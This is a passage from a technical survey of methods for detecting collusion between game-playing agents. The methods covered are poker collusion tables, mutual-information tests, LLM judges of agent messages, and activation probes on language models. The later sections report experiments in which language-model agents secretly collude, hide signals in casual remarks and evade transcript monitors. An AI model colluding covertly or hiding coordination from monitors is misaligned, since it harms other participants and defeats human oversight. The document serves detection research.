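To test the tables, Mazrooei and colleagues needed players they knew to be colluding. They found no suitable records of human play, so they trained programs to collude by changing what the programs tried to maximise. A colluder in seat *i* with a partner in seat *j* received the payoff

*û*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *λu*ⱼ,

where *u* is the payoff in the ordinary game and *λ* is the weight on the partner's winnings. CFR then worked out how to play the modified game. The partners did not see each other's cards, so this was collusion within the rules, not cheating. The game was a shortened form of limit Texas hold'em with three players, two private cards each, three shared cards and two betting rounds.

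The thesis gives the pair's average winnings for several weights. The players rotate seats so that honest play would earn zero. These figures, and all poker results below unless stated otherwise, are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Weight on the partner's winnings | Pair's winnings |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 53 |
| 0.999 | 53 |

If the weight is very close to 1, a colluder hardly cares which partner wins once the outsider has folded, so the two then play almost at random against each other. Mazrooei and colleagues used a weight of 0.9. The 2013 paper reports an advantage of 53 for this weight, but the thesis lists 53 for 0.99 and 58.7 for 0.9, so the paper's figure may come from the wrong row.

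### The test on fourteen agents

The test population contained seven types of agent, each in a strong and a weak version. Weak agents could tell apart only 25 groups of hands in the second betting round, compared with 3,700 for strong agents. The types were:

- two partners, who colluded when they sat together and otherwise played honestly;
- an honest player;
- a defender, who played a defensive strategy only when both partners were at the table;
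- a paranoid player, who always played defensively; and
- two accidental colluders, one who always favoured the player on the right and one who always favoured the player on the left.

Each of the 364 possible groups of three agents played a million hands. Each of the 91 pairs appeared in 12 groups, and the pair's final score was the average over those groups. Mazrooei and colleagues used two value functions, one from the strong honest player's strategy and one from a coarser strategy that none of the agents used. They repeated the analysis based on the coarser strategy, using only 100,000 hands per group.

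| Value function | Hands per group | Score | Strong colluders | Weak colluders | Fifth-ranked pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1st (101) | 2nd (39) | 9 |
| Strong | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2nd (109) | 3rd (45) | 5 |
| Coarser | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1st (89) | 4th (31) | 13 |
| Coarser | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2nd (111) | 3rd (42) | 14 |
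| Coarser | 100,000 | Total impact | 1st (88) | 4th (31) | 14 |
| Coarser | 100,000 | Marginal impact | 1st (73) | 3rd (30) | 4 |

The weak colluders lost money overall, yet they ranked between second and fourth in every list. Ranking the pairs by their winnings when seated together would have put them twelfth. The method therefore detected help that was largely not visible in the scores at the table.

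It did not separate deliberate from accidental collusion. The same two pairs of accidental colluders took the other two places in every top four. One pair was the strong agent that favours its right and the strong agent that favours its left. When the left-favouring agent sits to the right of the other, they favour each other just as partners would. The other pair was the strong and weak agents that favour their right.

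The thesis includes a score that counts only the smaller of the two members' contributions to the pair, to exclude one-way help. This score removed the two right-favouring agents from the top places but still ranked the pair of strong accidental colluders second. An investigator could distinguish this pair from real partners by changing the seating order, since accidental help, unlike deliberate help, goes to whoever sits in a particular seat.

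Mazrooei also tried counting only the members' effects on each other. On that score, the strong colluders ranked ninth and the weak ones seventeenth. Less than a tenth of the strong pair's total impact came from raising the partner's payoff directly, and most came from actions that raised the acting player's own payoff at the outsider's expense. Looking only for transfers between partners would miss this kind of collusion.

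The method also missed colluders who were too weak to benefit. In a second experiment in the thesis, the weak agents could only tell good cards from bad ones, and none of the scores identified the weak colluding pair. Mazrooei compares them to beginners who try to collude and end up harming each other.

At a million hands per group, the scores had a 95% margin of error of about 15. With a tenth as many hands, the margin should be about 47. The strong colluders' total impact of 88 would still be clearly above zero, but the weak colluders' 31 would not. Both pairs nevertheless stood out from most of the population.

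Mazrooei and colleagues describe the method as screening that helps human investigators decide whom to examine first. They do not claim it establishes that any particular pair is colluding. They expect it to also detect players who share cards, but did not test this.

### How many rounds an experiment needs

The number of rounds depends on how large the effect is compared with the luck in a single round. For a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula is

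*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the payoff in one round and *δ* is the gain to detect.

For a pair with a collusion index of 0.3 in the odd-one-out game, *δ* is 0.3 and *σ* is about 1.25, so the experiment needs about 136 rounds. With an index of 0.1, it would need about 1,200, because the number of rounds grows with the square of *σ*/*δ*.

These figures assume that the experimenter knows the baseline exactly. If the experimenter has to estimate it from a control arm, each arm needs about 270 rounds to detect an index of 0.3. Testing many pairs also requires more rounds, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 91 pairs requires about 320 rounds per pair, even with a known baseline. If agents remember earlier rounds, *n* counts sessions instead of rounds.

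Detecting collusion in poker takes far more data. In the shortened hold'em game, a pair's payoff has a standard deviation of roughly 2,800 per hand, so detecting a gain of 53 takes about 21,500 hands, and detecting a gain of 10 would take about 600,000. A poker site may have that much data. Mazrooei and colleagues cite a study in which professional online players often played more than 400,000 hands a year.

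Playing this many hands with language models is expensive. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em. This cost $323 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which took 636 hours. If a three-player hand costs the same per player, 21,500 hands would cost about $4,200 with three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and $25,000 with three copies of GPT-5.4. Repeating all 364 matches of the 2013 test with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $70 million.

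### Removing luck from the results

Experimenters can reduce the number of hands by subtracting the part of each result that was due to luck. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2006, the advantage-sum estimator, and the collusion table builds on the same idea. For each chance event, the analyst compares the value function after the actual outcome with its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

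adjusted payoff = actual payoff − Σ [*V*(actual outcome) − average *V* over possible outcomes].

The correction lowers the payoff of a player who is dealt a good hand and raises the payoff of a player who is dealt a bad one. The corrections average zero because the probabilities of the deal are known. The adjusted payoff is therefore unbiased for any value function fixed in advance, and a better value function only reduces the noise.

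For example, suppose the experimenter programs the outsider C in the odd-one-out game to choose at random, so its choice can count as a chance event. When A and B match, they receive either 0 or 2 depending on C, and the correction replaces both results with their average, 1. When they differ, they lose 1 whatever C does. For a pair that matches in 65% of rounds, the adjusted payoff still averages 0.3, but its variance falls from 1.56 to 0.91 and the required number of rounds from 136 to about 80. With random play as the reference strategy, the pair's total impact score equals this adjusted payoff, because the score leaves out C's column.

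Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, extended the method to the players' own random choices. Their estimator, AIVAT, requires the strategy of at least one player to go beyond the correction for chance. It works in two ways:

- It corrects for each action of a player whose strategy is known, just as the advantage-sum estimator corrects for the deal.
- It averages the result over all the private cards the known player could have held while acting in the same way, weighting each by how likely that player was to act so with those cards.

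In two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand by a little over 68%, so the same precision took about a tenth as many hands. The reduction depends on how well the value function fits the players. In two-player Leduc hold'em, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using one player's strategy when both players followed the equilibrium from which the value function was computed. When one of them called or raised at random instead, it removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies it used.

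AIVAT can change the apparent result of a match. The average win of 48 given earlier for Pluribus against five professionals was adjusted with AIVAT and has a standard error of 25. Before the adjustment, Pluribus had lost an average of 70 over the same hands, with a standard error of 88.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, used the same hands to show that choosing the value function after seeing the data can produce false results. When they adjusted the value function to minimise the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By adjusting it separately for each player, they could also obtain extremely small *p*-values both for the conclusion that the player had won and for the conclusion that the player had lost. The same freedom would let an investigator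 make a chosen pair appear to be colluding in a collusion table, so both the value function and the score should be fixed before the data are seen.

Kim and Sandholm reduced noise further by giving less weight to hands for which the value function is uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by 43% in their test, but it can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results.

### Which players' luck to remove

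AIVAT needs extra care when players might be colluding. It can estimate a pair's total payoff as easily as one player's, but its corrections for the players' actions assume that a known player's random choices are independent of everyone else's. Partners who share a hidden coin violate this assumption. If an analyst of the odd-one-out game treated A, B and C as independent coin-tossers and corrected for all their choices, the correction would remove the effect of collusion along with the luck. The adjusted payoff would be exactly zero in every round, however often A and B matched.

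Sharing cards can also invalidate averaging over the cards that A might have held. This method requires that the other players would have acted the same way whichever cards A held, but B might have acted differently if B could see them. An experimenter should therefore correct for the deal and for the outsider's choices, using the outsider's known or carefully estimated policy, but not for the suspects' choices. Averaging over the outsider's cards is still valid because the partners can't see them.

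### Language models and an equilibrium reference

The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* now uses AIVAT to evaluate language models. Each model plays against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium, and Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth as many hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which uses the same service to test a poker-playing method for language models, reports a thirtyfold reduction. This difference affects how many hands a study should plan for, since 5,000 hands with AIVAT would be worth about 50,000 unadjusted hands under the first estimate and 150,000 under the second.

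The best model in the benchmark, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with a reported error of 3. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4, with an error of 8.6, and the much older GPT-4 lost 136.2. In thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used above, the best model lost 160, with an error of 30. If that is a standard error, an experiment this precise would detect a gain of 53 less than half the time, even after AIVAT. The benchmark has only two players, so it cannot measure collusion.

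Losses this large can also look like collusion in the tables. The best model loses about three times as much to its mistakes as the colluders in the 2013 test gained by working together, although the games are different. If the reference strategy is an equilibrium, every mistake appears in the model's column as harm to itself and help to someone else. A pair can then get a high score because one member keeps making errors that happen to benefit the other.

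Some mistakes have nothing to do with the opponent. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating cards of different suits as matching. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three smaller models on five two-player games, always using the model's most likely reply. The equilibrium strategy varied its action with the state in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of those, the model's action never varied with the state. A model that always calls, for instance, would lose chips to whoever held the better hand, and a collusion table would record those losses as help.

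Even honest models that play equally well can appear to collude. Suppose three copies of a model, A, B and C, play the odd-one-out game, and each independently chooses heads 77% of the time. Their positions are identical, so each earns zero on average. But if the value function assumes that every player chooses heads half the time, A and B have an average total impact of 0.29, almost the same as for a pair with a collusion index of 0.3. The error comes from treating C's choices as fair coin tosses when C also prefers heads.

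The results in a collusion table also depend on which equilibrium it is based on. In three-player Kuhn poker, a table based on the quiet equilibrium would give Players 2 and 3 a total impact of 1/96 of a chip per hand if Player 2 followed the bluffing equilibrium without colluding.

A better reference is how the same models play when they have no opportunity to collude. In a small game, the experimenter can estimate their policies in the control arm and calculate the value function from the game tree. For larger games, Mazrooei proposes using past hands to learn a value function that makes the table entries less noisy, but leaves testing this to future work. Kim and Sandholm's results imply that the hands used to learn the value function should be separate from those used to look for collusion.

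The experimenter can also calculate a table for each arm with the same value function and subtract one from the other. Mistakes that the models make in both arms then largely cancel, leaving the change in how the suspects treat each other and the outsider. The comparison needs more hands because both tables contain noise. The control arm must also be similar in every other respect. If a private channel makes the prompts longer and the models play worse as a result, the control agents should receive messages of similar length that carry no information about the game.

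## Evidence in joint actions, messages and internal states

A collusion table can show that one player's moves helped another, but a habitual mistake or a shared bias can produce the same totals. To find out whether two players coordinated, an analyst can also check whether their moves depend on each other, read what they wrote, and examine the models' internal states during play.

### Mutual information between moves

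In the odd-one-out game, partners who follow a hidden coin each choose heads half the time, just as honest players do. Only the combination of their choices is unusual. Mutual information measures how much one player's move reveals about the other's. For moves *X* and *Y*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of two moves occurring together, *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the players choose independently, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. With a hidden coin, "both heads" and "both tails" each have probability 1/2, when independent choices would give 1/4. Each contributes ½ × log₂ 2, or half a bit, for a total of one bit.

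| How the partners play | Each chooses heads | They match | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Hidden coin in every round | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Hidden coin in 30% of rounds | 50% | 65% | 0.066 |
| Independently, with a bias to heads | 77% | 65% | 0 |
| Always heads | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The pair that uses a coin in 30% of rounds and the pair biased towards heads have the same collusion index and match equally often, so counting matches would not distinguish them. However, only the first pair's moves have any mutual information. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) makes the same point about learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma. It compares a competitive record and a collusive one in which the agents choose the same action in the same number of rounds. It also proves that if the agents' moves are entirely uncorrelated, the agents never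 come to find collusion optimal, whatever the game's exact payoffs.

That theorem is about how agents learn to collude, so it can't be used to rule out collusion between agents that settled their moves in advance. If two partners agree always to choose heads, the mutual information between their moves is zero because the moves never vary. The same is true of two sellers who always charge the same high price.

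Mutual information also determines how quickly evidence builds up. Rose and colleagues describe a sequential test that an analyst can run during play. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by the ratio of the outcome's probability if the pair is colluding to its probability if the pair is honest. For a pair suspected of matching in 65% of rounds, a match multiplies the score by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 and a mismatch by 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If the analyst raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of accusing an honest pair is at most 5%, however long the session lasts. The logarithm of a colluding pair's score grows by an average of 0.066 bits per round, which equals the pair's mutual information, so the score takes about 70 rounds to reach 20. If honest agents match more than half the time because they all prefer heads, the guarantee fails, and the analyst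 should use the match rate from the control arm in place of 0.5.

An estimate of mutual information from a short record is usually too high, because it can't fall below zero and chance alone makes it positive. For independent players with *k* and *m* possible moves, the average error over *n* rounds is roughly (*k* − 1)(*m* − 1)/(2*n* ln 2) bits. Over 100 rounds, this is 0.007 bits with two moves each and about 0.6 bits with ten bet sizes each. The second error is nine times the true value for the pair that uses a coin in 30% of rounds. To correct for this bias, the analyst can shuffle one player's moves among the rounds many times, recalculate the mutual information each time, and check that the original estimate exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

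Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed mutual information between agents' actions as a sign of collusion that doesn't depend on the particular game. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, and that it was also effective when extended to poker. Collusion is easier to detect in rock-paper-scissors because good honest play is random, so any dependence between players stands out. Two partners who always made the same random throw would have a mutual information of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In poker, honest players' moves also depend on one another, so the analyst has to separate that dependence from the dependence due to collusion.

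### Dependence between honest players

Suppose two honest poker players see the same shared card, which is favourable half the time. Each independently bets with probability 0.9 if the card is favourable and 0.1 if it is not. Across all hands, they take the same action 82% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 0.32 bits between their actions. This is almost five times as much as for the pair that follows a hidden coin in 30% of rounds, although neither player is responding to the other.

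The remedy is to condition on the public information. The analyst groups the hands by what both players could see, calculates the mutual information within each group, and averages the results:

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z* = *z*),

where *Z* is the public information. In the example the shared card explains all of the dependence, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

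When players act in turn, the public information includes the earlier bets. A player who folds after an opponent's bet is obviously reacting to it, and that is ordinary poker. A sharper test uses the hidden cards, which an experimenter can look up afterwards. Once the analyst fixes B's information set, meaning B's card and everything B has seen, an honest B's move cannot depend on A's card, and

*I*(B's move; A's card | B's card, public history) = 0.

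Suppose that in three-player Kuhn poker C opens with a bet and B, who acts next, holds the King. An honest B calls equally often whatever A holds. If A and B are partners who can see each other's cards, they do better if B always folds when A holds the Ace, because A will call, and sometimes calls when A holds another card. That difference in how often B calls would reveal the collusion, and the analyst needs no reference strategy to find it.

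The test also detects codes in which A signals a card through bets whose meaning depends on a key the partners agreed on privately, because B then acts on A's card in a way that the public bets do not explain. It misses codes without a key, because the bets reveal the card to anyone who knows the code and the conditional mutual information stays at zero. It also misses partners who only favour each other with legal moves, such as raising after every raise by the partner. To detect such favouritism, the analyst can check whether B's move depends on who made the previous raise when the cards, bets and positions are the same.

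Conditioning on the situation is easy in a game as small as three-player Kuhn poker. In full-size poker, most situations occur only once, so the analyst has to merge similar ones, and merging too many brings back the false alarm. Other common causes don't appear in the public record. For instance, copies of one language model may react the same way to a phrase in the prompt, and two players may both do well because both are skilled.

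Skilled teams can be mistaken for colluders when collusion is inferred from final rankings. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) studies an online game in which twenty teams fight until one remains, and some opposing teams secretly agree not to attack each other. If the final order were random, two particular teams would finish next to each other in the top ten with a probability of 0.047, and would do so in exactly three matches out of five with a probability of 0.00094. But strong teams regularly finish near the top, so two of them can repeatedly finish next to each other without colluding. In one dataset, Greige and colleagues found 6,771 pairs of opponents who finished in the top ten with an average rank difference of two or less, while the game's designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders.

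Greige and colleagues therefore combine several signs, including how close the teams start to each other, whether the players also play as teammates, and how often they appear in the same matches. A program picks out the most unusual pairs for the designers to examine. The program doesn't punish anyone automatically, because Greige and colleagues consider banning an innocent player worse than missing a colluder.

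Even moves that depend on a particular opponent aren't always collusive. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which the leading entries' routine for recovering from misunderstandings happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in three other programs, so those programs seemed to be letting the leaders exploit them. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable if the trigger is itself a reasonable move. An experimenter with language models has more options than a tournament organiser, and can have the suspected agent play with unfamiliar agents that make the same triggering move. If it gives way to them as well, its behaviour doesn't depend on who its partner is.

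### What agents write to each other

Agents that communicate sometimes describe their plans outright. Partners in Zeng and Rudzicz's *Liar's Bar* games did this in secret messages. Because reading thousands of messages by hand is slow, researchers often use another language model as a judge to rate each transcript for signs of collusion.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared such ratings with what the agents did. Their agents were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software tickets and scheduling meetings. They first discussed the task over several rounds and then chose their actions. The group had a known total reward, which the researchers could divide into a part for each agent. This allowed three measures based on actions:

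- *Overall regret* is how far the group's total reward fell below the best it could have achieved together.
- An *agent's regret* is how much more it could have earned with a different action while the others' actions stayed the same.
- *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members.

Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rate the messages from 0 to 5 for likelihood of collusion. They averaged the ratings over three versions of the prompt and compared them with human annotations.

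In the main experiment, two agents had a secret channel in addition to the one that everyone could read. In the control arm, all agents had only the common channel. The researchers tested nineteen models with cooperative prompts, and again with prompts that told the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from the control arm | Cooperative prompts | Prompts to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
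| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

With cooperative prompts, at least nine models gave the pair an advantage without raising the judge's rating by as much as a point. Nakamura and colleagues call this hidden collusion. The count alone is weak evidence, because even if the channel had no effect, random variation would raise the advantage in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The count of 15 in the other condition is much harder to attribute to chance.

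A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to organise their work. In one message from the cooperative condition, an agent says it will copy a poster and suggests that its partner take something else to avoid duplicating work. A pair could gain an advantage this way without intending any harm. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication. A second control arm, in which the two agents had an extra channel that everyone could read, would help separate the two effects.

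The opposite mismatch, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", occurs when agents plan to collude but often choose harmless actions. With prompts to favour the pair, 15 models showed an increase on each measure, so at most four can have raised the judge's rating without giving the pair any advantage. The hospital task suggests that one reason plans fail is a lack of useful actions. When the researchers told coalitions to damage the group's result even at their own expense, those that included the agent in charge of shared resources raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions, and with Kimi-K2-Instruct overall regret stayed at 0.07, about the same as in normal operation.

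Persuasive messages could backfire. When colluders claimed authority over the others, their own regret rose to as much as 2.65 times the level without persuasion, because they all converged on the task that suited them best. Across the nineteen models, the correlation between coalition advantage and the judge's rating was −0.24 with cooperative prompts and −0.14 with the others. Neither can be distinguished from zero with so few models, so a judge's rating cannot replace a measurement of harm.

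### Regret in competitive games

COLOSSEUM measures regret against a cooperative optimum, a baseline that doesn't transfer directly to competitive games. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always sum to zero, so overall regret is zero whether or not two of them collude.

Coalition advantage can still be calculated, but it may add little. In the odd-one-out game, only the player who differs from the others has any regret, because that player lost 2 and would have lost nothing by matching. If C is the odd one out, the pair's advantage is 2. If A or B is the odd one out, the advantage is −1, because the regret of 2 is averaged over the two partners. These values equal the pair's payoffs, so the average advantage equals the collusion index and cannot separate a hidden coin from a shared bias.

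When cards are hidden, regret over single actions also mixes bad luck with bad play. A player who folds the Queen to a bluff has positive regret once the cards are known, even if folding was the best policy. An outsider with an unlucky run of cards would therefore have high regret, and any two opponents would appear to have an advantage. The deviation gains described earlier avoid this problem because they compare whole policies over all the cards a player might face.

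### The limits of a transcript

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on when it reads the transcript. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. The evidence favoured one of two options, but some members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other without being noticed. Two language-model judges rated the public discussion. The paper reports their accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive episode scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

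Both judges scored 0.97 on transcripts that included the vote, but only 0.67 on transcripts that stopped before it. By definition, successful colluders voted for the wrong option, so a transcript that includes the vote contains the answer. A simple rule that flagged any episode with such a vote scored 0.990. A judge in a card game would have the same unfair advantage if its transcript included the final chip counts.

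In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. To estimate how many attempts any monitor could detect by reading the messages, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the option that each public message supported and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes, the classifier caught 5% of the attempts. They treat this as an upper bound for such monitors, but one of their judges caught 25% at the same false-alarm rate, so the messages must contain clues other than the positions.

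Colluders can also hide signals in innocent-looking text. In one of Rose and colleagues' tasks, a blackjack player counts cards and tells a partner the count through casual remarks at the table. Even when given examples of collusion, a judge based on Claude Sonnet detected only 11 of 20 such runs. In another environment that Rose and colleagues examined, collusion arose without instructions, and only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes contained any statement of the coordination.

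### Probes on the models' activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model or its input. Rose and colleagues train probes for collusion on NARCBench, a set of scenarios that they run both with honest agents and with some agents secretly instructed to collude. NARCBench has three parts:

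- *Core* contains 50 committee discussions in 17 fields.
- *Transfer* contains six other types of task, such as sabotaging a code review.
- *Stego* contains the blackjack games with hidden signals.

The method records each agent's activations at the end of its public message and fits the probe to separate colluders from honest agents. In a new run, the probe scores each agent, and a rule combines these scores into one for the group. One rule takes the highest individual score, and another assumes exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues found that no rule was best on every task, and no test is known to be best for every possible coalition and signal strength.

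Probes trained only on committees detected collusion in the blackjack games, where the judges had largely failed. The best rule for each of four models reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, though these figures are somewhat optimistic because each rule was chosen after the results were known. The probes transferred only partially to collusion that arose without instructions.

### Comparing pairs without labels

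Probes require labelled examples of collusion, which an analyst may not have for a tactic that nobody anticipated. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) introduced J-PACT, a method that doesn't need labels. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into words that the model is disposed to say. J-PACT looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group.

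The method describes each agent's activations as a mixture of at most 25 word directions and calculates each word's share of the mixture. If a word *c* has shares *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ in the mixtures of agents *i* and *j*, their overlap on that word is the geometric mean *g*ᵢⱼ = √(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ). The method then subtracts the average overlap between members of the pair and agents outside it, and sets negative results to zero.

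Suppose the word "secret" makes up 4% of A's mixture, 9% of B's, and 1% of C's and D's. The overlap between A and B is 6%. A overlaps with each outsider by 2% and B by 3%, for an average of 2.5%. Subtracting this average from 6% gives a contrast of 3.5% for A and B. Words that the task puts into every agent's mixture largely cancel out. J-PACT averages the contrasts over words, layers and rounds, and the pair with the highest average becomes the suspect.

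Molinari and Bettineschi tested the method on four open-weight models, from GPT-OSS-20B to the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the average AUROC.

| NARCBench part | Probe trained on labels | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Transfer | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Stego | 0.999 | 0.991 |

J-PACT improves with more observations. Its AUROC on the committee tasks rose from 0.78 with one round to 0.92 with three. In 99% of the cases where it detected collusion on these tasks, it flagged either the colluding pair or the two honest agents. With four agents it can't distinguish the colluding pair from the honest one, because the agents outside either pair form the other pair. This ambiguity would disappear in a three-player game.

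The method fails on Transfer because it assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. The Transfer scenarios give agents different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, so two honest reviewers share concepts that the developer lacks. The scenarios also provide only one observation per agent. Poker players have different seats and cards, so two honest players with strong hands might also share concepts. Rotating the seats and averaging over many deals would probably reduce this problem, but Molinari and Bettineschi did not test the method on poker.

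The researchers also examined activations just before the agents replied. Of 100 colluding agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest readings, compared with 33 of the same agents when given honest instructions. The researchers chose the words partly because these were common in the colluders' readings, so the difference may be smaller on new data.

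An intervention in the blackjack games provides stronger evidence. The researchers swapped the directions corresponding to "Negative" (a low card count) and "HOT" (a high card count) in the receiving partner's activations. The receiver then read 57% of low counts as high, up from 2%, while swapping the directions of random word pairs had no such effect. The receiver therefore used the "Negative" and "HOT" directions to decode the secret signal.

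### Instructions or decisions

Probes can reach high scores without detecting a decision to collude. In NARCBench, only the colluders receive instructions to collude, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instructions. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not separate the colluders from these agents (AUROC 0.46).

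Training the probe on the refusers as well raised its AUROC to 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model processed. The probe flagged 90% of the episodes in which the colluders made a private deal or voted for the target, and still flagged 59% of those in which they did neither.

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents identical instructions that let them decide whether to collude, and trained a probe on their activations to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios, so the activations contain information about the decision. It was much weaker at monitoring whole committees, where even the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not help.

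J-PACT may have a similar weakness. The colluding pair has private instructions and a private conversation that the other agents have not seen, which could put shared concepts into the partners' activations even if both refused to collude. Molinari and Bettineschi compare colluders with honest agents but do not include agents that were told to collude and refused. In a card-game experiment, giving one pair a secret channel could raise its J-PACT score before it made any collusive move. A suitable control would give two agents the same channel and kind of conversation but tell them to play honestly.

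Both methods also need access to the activations, so they can't be used on commercial models available only through an online service. J-PACT further requires all agents to run the same model, because word directions aren't comparable across different models.

### When the evidence disagrees

| Evidence | What it needs | What it can miss | What it can mistake for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | Many rounds, the public history and, for the sharpest test, the private cards | Agreements that never vary, and favours too rare to measure | Shared reactions, skill and common habits |
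| Messages | Access to every channel the agents use | Codes and unspoken agreements | Ordinary division of labour, and plans that nobody carries out |
| Activations | Open weights, plus labelled examples for a probe or interchangeable agents for J-PACT | Collusion unlike the training examples, or between agents with different roles | Instructions that an agent refused, and private text that two agents both read |

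Text sometimes reveals more about collusion than activations do. Mohsin and Rahman applied their activation probe to another team's recordings of agents who began to collude without instructions and discussed it openly. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89. In blackjack games where agents used hidden signals, the probe did better than the text classifier.

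Disagreement between actions, messages and internal states can also help describe what happened. If two agents write down a plan but their moves are independent and the outsider loses nothing extra, they attempted to collude and failed. If B's moves depend on A's hidden card and no message explains it, the experimenter should look for a code or an unmonitored channel. A high probe score with honest moves and harmless messages may only mean that the agent has read an instruction to collude.

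The experimenter can replay the same hands, replacing A's messages with neutral ones of the same length. If B's moves no longer depend on A's card, the messages carried the information. If they still do, the partners have another way to share it.

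## Opponents that do not play rationally

The equilibrium baseline assumes that every player responds as well as it can to the others, and the coalition ceiling assumes the same of the outsider. Language models often don't play this well. When an outsider plays badly, its opponents can profit without any agreement, and an analyst who compares their winnings with the equilibrium baseline may mistake that profit for collusion.

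### How far the models are from equilibrium

Kingston and colleagues tested three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and two other small games. They compared each decision with an equilibrium computed by CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision, they also asked the model, in a separate prompt, for the probability of each hidden state the opponent could be in.

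In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet. In the equilibrium worked out at the beginning, the opponent always bets with the King and bets one time in three with the Jack, so after a bet the opponent holds the King with probability 3/4. A player who believes the two cards are equally likely is off by 0.25 in total variation distance, the measure introduced earlier for punishment. The three models' stated beliefs were, on average, between 0.25 and 0.29 from the equilibrium beliefs. A player who never updated its initial beliefs would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23.

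The models' moves didn't follow their stated beliefs closely either. Between 39% and 53% of the moves were best responses to those beliefs, while random moves would have been best responses 36% to 38% of the time. The true inconsistency may be smaller, because the belief prompt assumed an unexploitable opponent and the move prompt did not.

As noted in the discussion of collusion tables, some models also played the same move whatever cards they held. Much of this rigidity came from always taking the model's most likely reply. Of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent that could reveal it, 16 were completely rigid under that rule, but only 5 were when the models sampled their replies with a little randomness. The prompt's wording also mattered. Under an earlier version, OLMo mostly responded to its cards in Kuhn poker and Mistral never did, while under the later version the reverse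 was true. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model will depart from equilibrium in the same way under a different prompt or different sampling settings.

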